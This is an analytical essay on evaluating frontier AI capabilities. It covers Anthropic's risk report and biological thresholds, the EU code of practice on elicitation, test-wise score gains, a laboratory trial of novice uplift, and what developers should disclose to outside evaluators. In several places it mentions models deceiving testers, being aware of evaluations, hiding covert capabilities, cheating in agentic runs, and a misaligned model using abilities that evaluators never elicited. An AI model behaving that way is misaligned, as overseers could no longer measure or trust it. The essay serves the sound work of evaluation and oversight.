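The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment across situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. These correspond roughly to "cannot", "will not" and a plan for "might". The report also lists ways in which it could be wrong, including stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes. This partly declares its assumptions, but nothing obliges Anthropic to stop if outsiders find its justification weak.

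Anthropic uses two thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model.

Comparing a model with its predecessor saves work, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second. If Anthropic had elicited too little from Mythos 5.1, a similar result for Opus 5.5 would repeat the error. In November, Anthropic again concluded that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, was below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

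It can be hard to judge how much effort was made before concluding that a model "cannot" do a task. In one test of biological sequence design, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and up to a million tokens. Whether that was enough depends on how the model scores with two million or ten million. If the score has levelled off, the budget probably wasn't the obstacle, but if it is still rising, the conclusion should be that the model "did not" do the task within this budget.

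### What the EU requires

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

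The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced in full by the Future of Life Institute, requires elicitation to match the skills of likely misusers and the way people will use the model, and to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. Test teams must also have the engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is.

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and tendencies, so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range likely to be attainable. This definition covers more than drawing out abilities the model already has. If attackers could teach a model a new ability with a little fine-tuning, a developer can't dismiss the resulting gain in score just because the ability is new.

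Besides the duty to elicit, the Code requires internal and external validity, which means that results must be as accurate as possible in the test setting and a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it. A higher score is therefore not enough on its own. The glossary's examples of good practice include controlling for confounding factors, reducing spurious correlations, keeping test data out of training and inspecting transcripts in detail. A prompt that tells the model to pick the longest option might satisfy a careless reading of the duty to elicit, but the resulting score would fail both validity requirements if the developer used it to claim that the model has the tested capability.

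Under the Code, companies must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin accounts for factors including later improvements in capability, under-elicitation, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the danger line is 60, a model scores 55, and better scaffolds have typically added ten points to similar models in the year after release. The developer should plan for a score of 65 and treat the model as over the line.

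The Code gives under-elicitation as its example of a faulty assessment and doesn't mention scores inflated by the test. That omission is reasonable for tests of dangerous capabilities, where an inflated score overstates the danger. On behaviour tests, an inflated score makes a model look safer than it is, so the margin should also cover inflation.

### Which gains would help an attacker?

A gain matters for a claim about misuse if an attacker could get the same benefit on the real task. A gain from reminding the model to check its work therefore counts, but a gain from a habit of picking the longest answer option does not, because the real task has no answer options to choose from.

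Whether other gains count as evidence of a dangerous capability depends on the threat being evaluated. An agent that succeeds by finding a published walkthrough has given little evidence that it can attack an unfamiliar network. But many real attacks use known flaws with published instructions, and for a claim about those attacks, the search is part of the task. The evaluator should still check that the agent can adapt what it finds to a different target.

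Giving the model several attempts is a less obvious case. Suppose it succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%.

Someone attacking a network can use all five attempts, because they can see whether each one worked. But a person with five different sets of laboratory instructions may have no easy way to tell which is right, and if they can try only one, the relevant figure is still 20%.

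When a model acts on its own, the risk isn't limited by what a human attacker can elicit. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model might use abilities that evaluators never managed to elicit. They therefore think that evaluators with better access to a model than attackers have could in principle justify saying it "cannot" do something when the risk is misuse, but they know of no way to justify that claim when the risk is the model acting autonomously. The indirect evidence in METR's and Anthropic's 2026 assessments may make the claim more plausible for autonomous models, but it doesn't establish an upper bound on their abilities.

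### Should evaluators count every gain?

Evaluators often can't tell whether a gain is genuine, and missing a dangerous capability may be far worse than raising a false alarm. This is the best argument for counting every gain. Let q be the probability that a gain is genuine, M the cost of ignoring a genuine one, and F the cost of acting on a false one. Counting the gain costs less on average if

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (F + M).

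If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should count any gain with more than about a 2% chance of being genuine. METR's guidelines also lean toward counting gains in unclear cases, and the Code refers to the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

The calculation is sound for a single decision, but F is easy to underestimate. Safeguards against dangerous uses also block some harmless ones. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Claude Opus 5.5, but it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false positives. A margin like this blocks some harmless requests from students and security researchers.

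Counting test-wise gains also makes thresholds less useful. Llama 3.3 70B scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio with the questions hidden, so a danger threshold at 50% would flag a model for its skill at reading answer options. If most models cross the threshold this way, it no longer helps developers or regulators decide which models need safeguards.

A developer may respond to scores inflated by cues by raising the threshold, but fixing the test is better because a higher threshold can create the opposite error. If cues add 15 points for most models, the developer might raise the threshold from 50 to 65. A later model that ignores the cues but has enough real knowledge to score 60 would then pass as safe.

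Precaution also requires a different rule for behaviour tests, where an improvement is a reason to trust the model. A cautious evaluator counts doubtful evidence of danger but discounts doubtful evidence of safety, so counting every improvement in behaviour would be reckless.

A developer can act on a doubtful gain without claiming that it is real. It can keep the safeguards on for now, report the gain separately as unexplained, and set a deadline for finding its cause. This protects the public and keeps a flaw in the test out of the official estimate of what the model can do.

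### Test scores and help in a real laboratory

For many threats, the important question is how much a model helps a person, which a test of the model alone can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this. The researchers randomly gave 77 of 153 participants with little laboratory experience access to leading language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet only.

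The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had done well on biology benchmarks, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

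The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

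Only the last difference was statistically significant, and people's attendance may have depended on how well they were doing. Still, the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

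These results don't support the claim that language models cannot help novices. So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also doesn't show that the models' benchmark scores were test-wise. Participants may have failed to elicit correct answers that the models could have given. Those with language models had only four hours of training in using them, and forty per cent never uploaded an image, which a model could have used to help diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks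 may overstate the help that untrained novices get and that their own trial may understate what more skilled novices could achieve.

Part of the gap probably comes from the demands of laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high. The groups scored similarly on one long-form virology test, however. Novices in that study could evidently get useful answers from a model, but a successful experiment also takes manual skill and the ability to see when something is going wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

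A real attempt would be harder than the trial, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. But participants also had no specialised biology tools or custom scaffolds, and the models dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to the group with language models only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and it should not be applied directly to the much stronger models of late 2026. The method applies to those models better than the result does, since only a trial with people can show how much of a model's measured capability its users can put to use.

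### What outsiders need to see

Nobody outside a company can judge a gain from the final score. The most useful disclosures are these:

| What to disclose | What it lets outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| The claim, the threat and the danger line, as written before testing | Whether the gain is relevant |
| Scores before and after elicitation, and how many set-ups the evaluators tried | Whether luck could explain the gain |
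| The final prompt, tools, training examples and budget | Whether an attacker could do the same, and whether the answers were in the prompt |
| The score under each way of treating doubtful runs | How much depends on the evaluators' judgement |
| Transcripts, including new successes | Whether the model did the task |
| The exact version of the model and the safeguards in force | Whether the result applies to what the company released |

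For the invented model in the running example, a good report would give the original score of 45, the score of 55 after the formatting fix and the score of 65 with the longest-option hint. It would use 55 as the best estimate on this test and explain that the last ten points came from a cue. With all three scores reported, a reader who disagreed could use a different one.

The Code requires companies to include much of this in the report they send to the EU's AI Office. They must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model, and they must update the report if later developments seriously undermine the validity of their tests. They don't explicitly have to say how many set-ups they tried. They may send the report through a secure channel, so the public won't necessarily see it.

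Companies must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help readers understand the test but are a weak check for loopholes. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs, five random runs will include no cheating about 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should when a result is close to a threshold.

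Outside evaluators need access to the model as well as documents. The Code says test teams should have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. Companies must generally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

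In practice, access in 2026 was often narrower. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API and could see the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied. That can be enough for a broad judgement about trends, but the scores don't show which gains are test-wise unless someone can examine the runs behind them.

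METR (2026) tested a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on similar terms. In both cases the agreement was unpaid, and METR wrote the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement, so readers can take it into account. By November, METR had also published a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information. METR refers readers to that assessment for its broader view because its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September.
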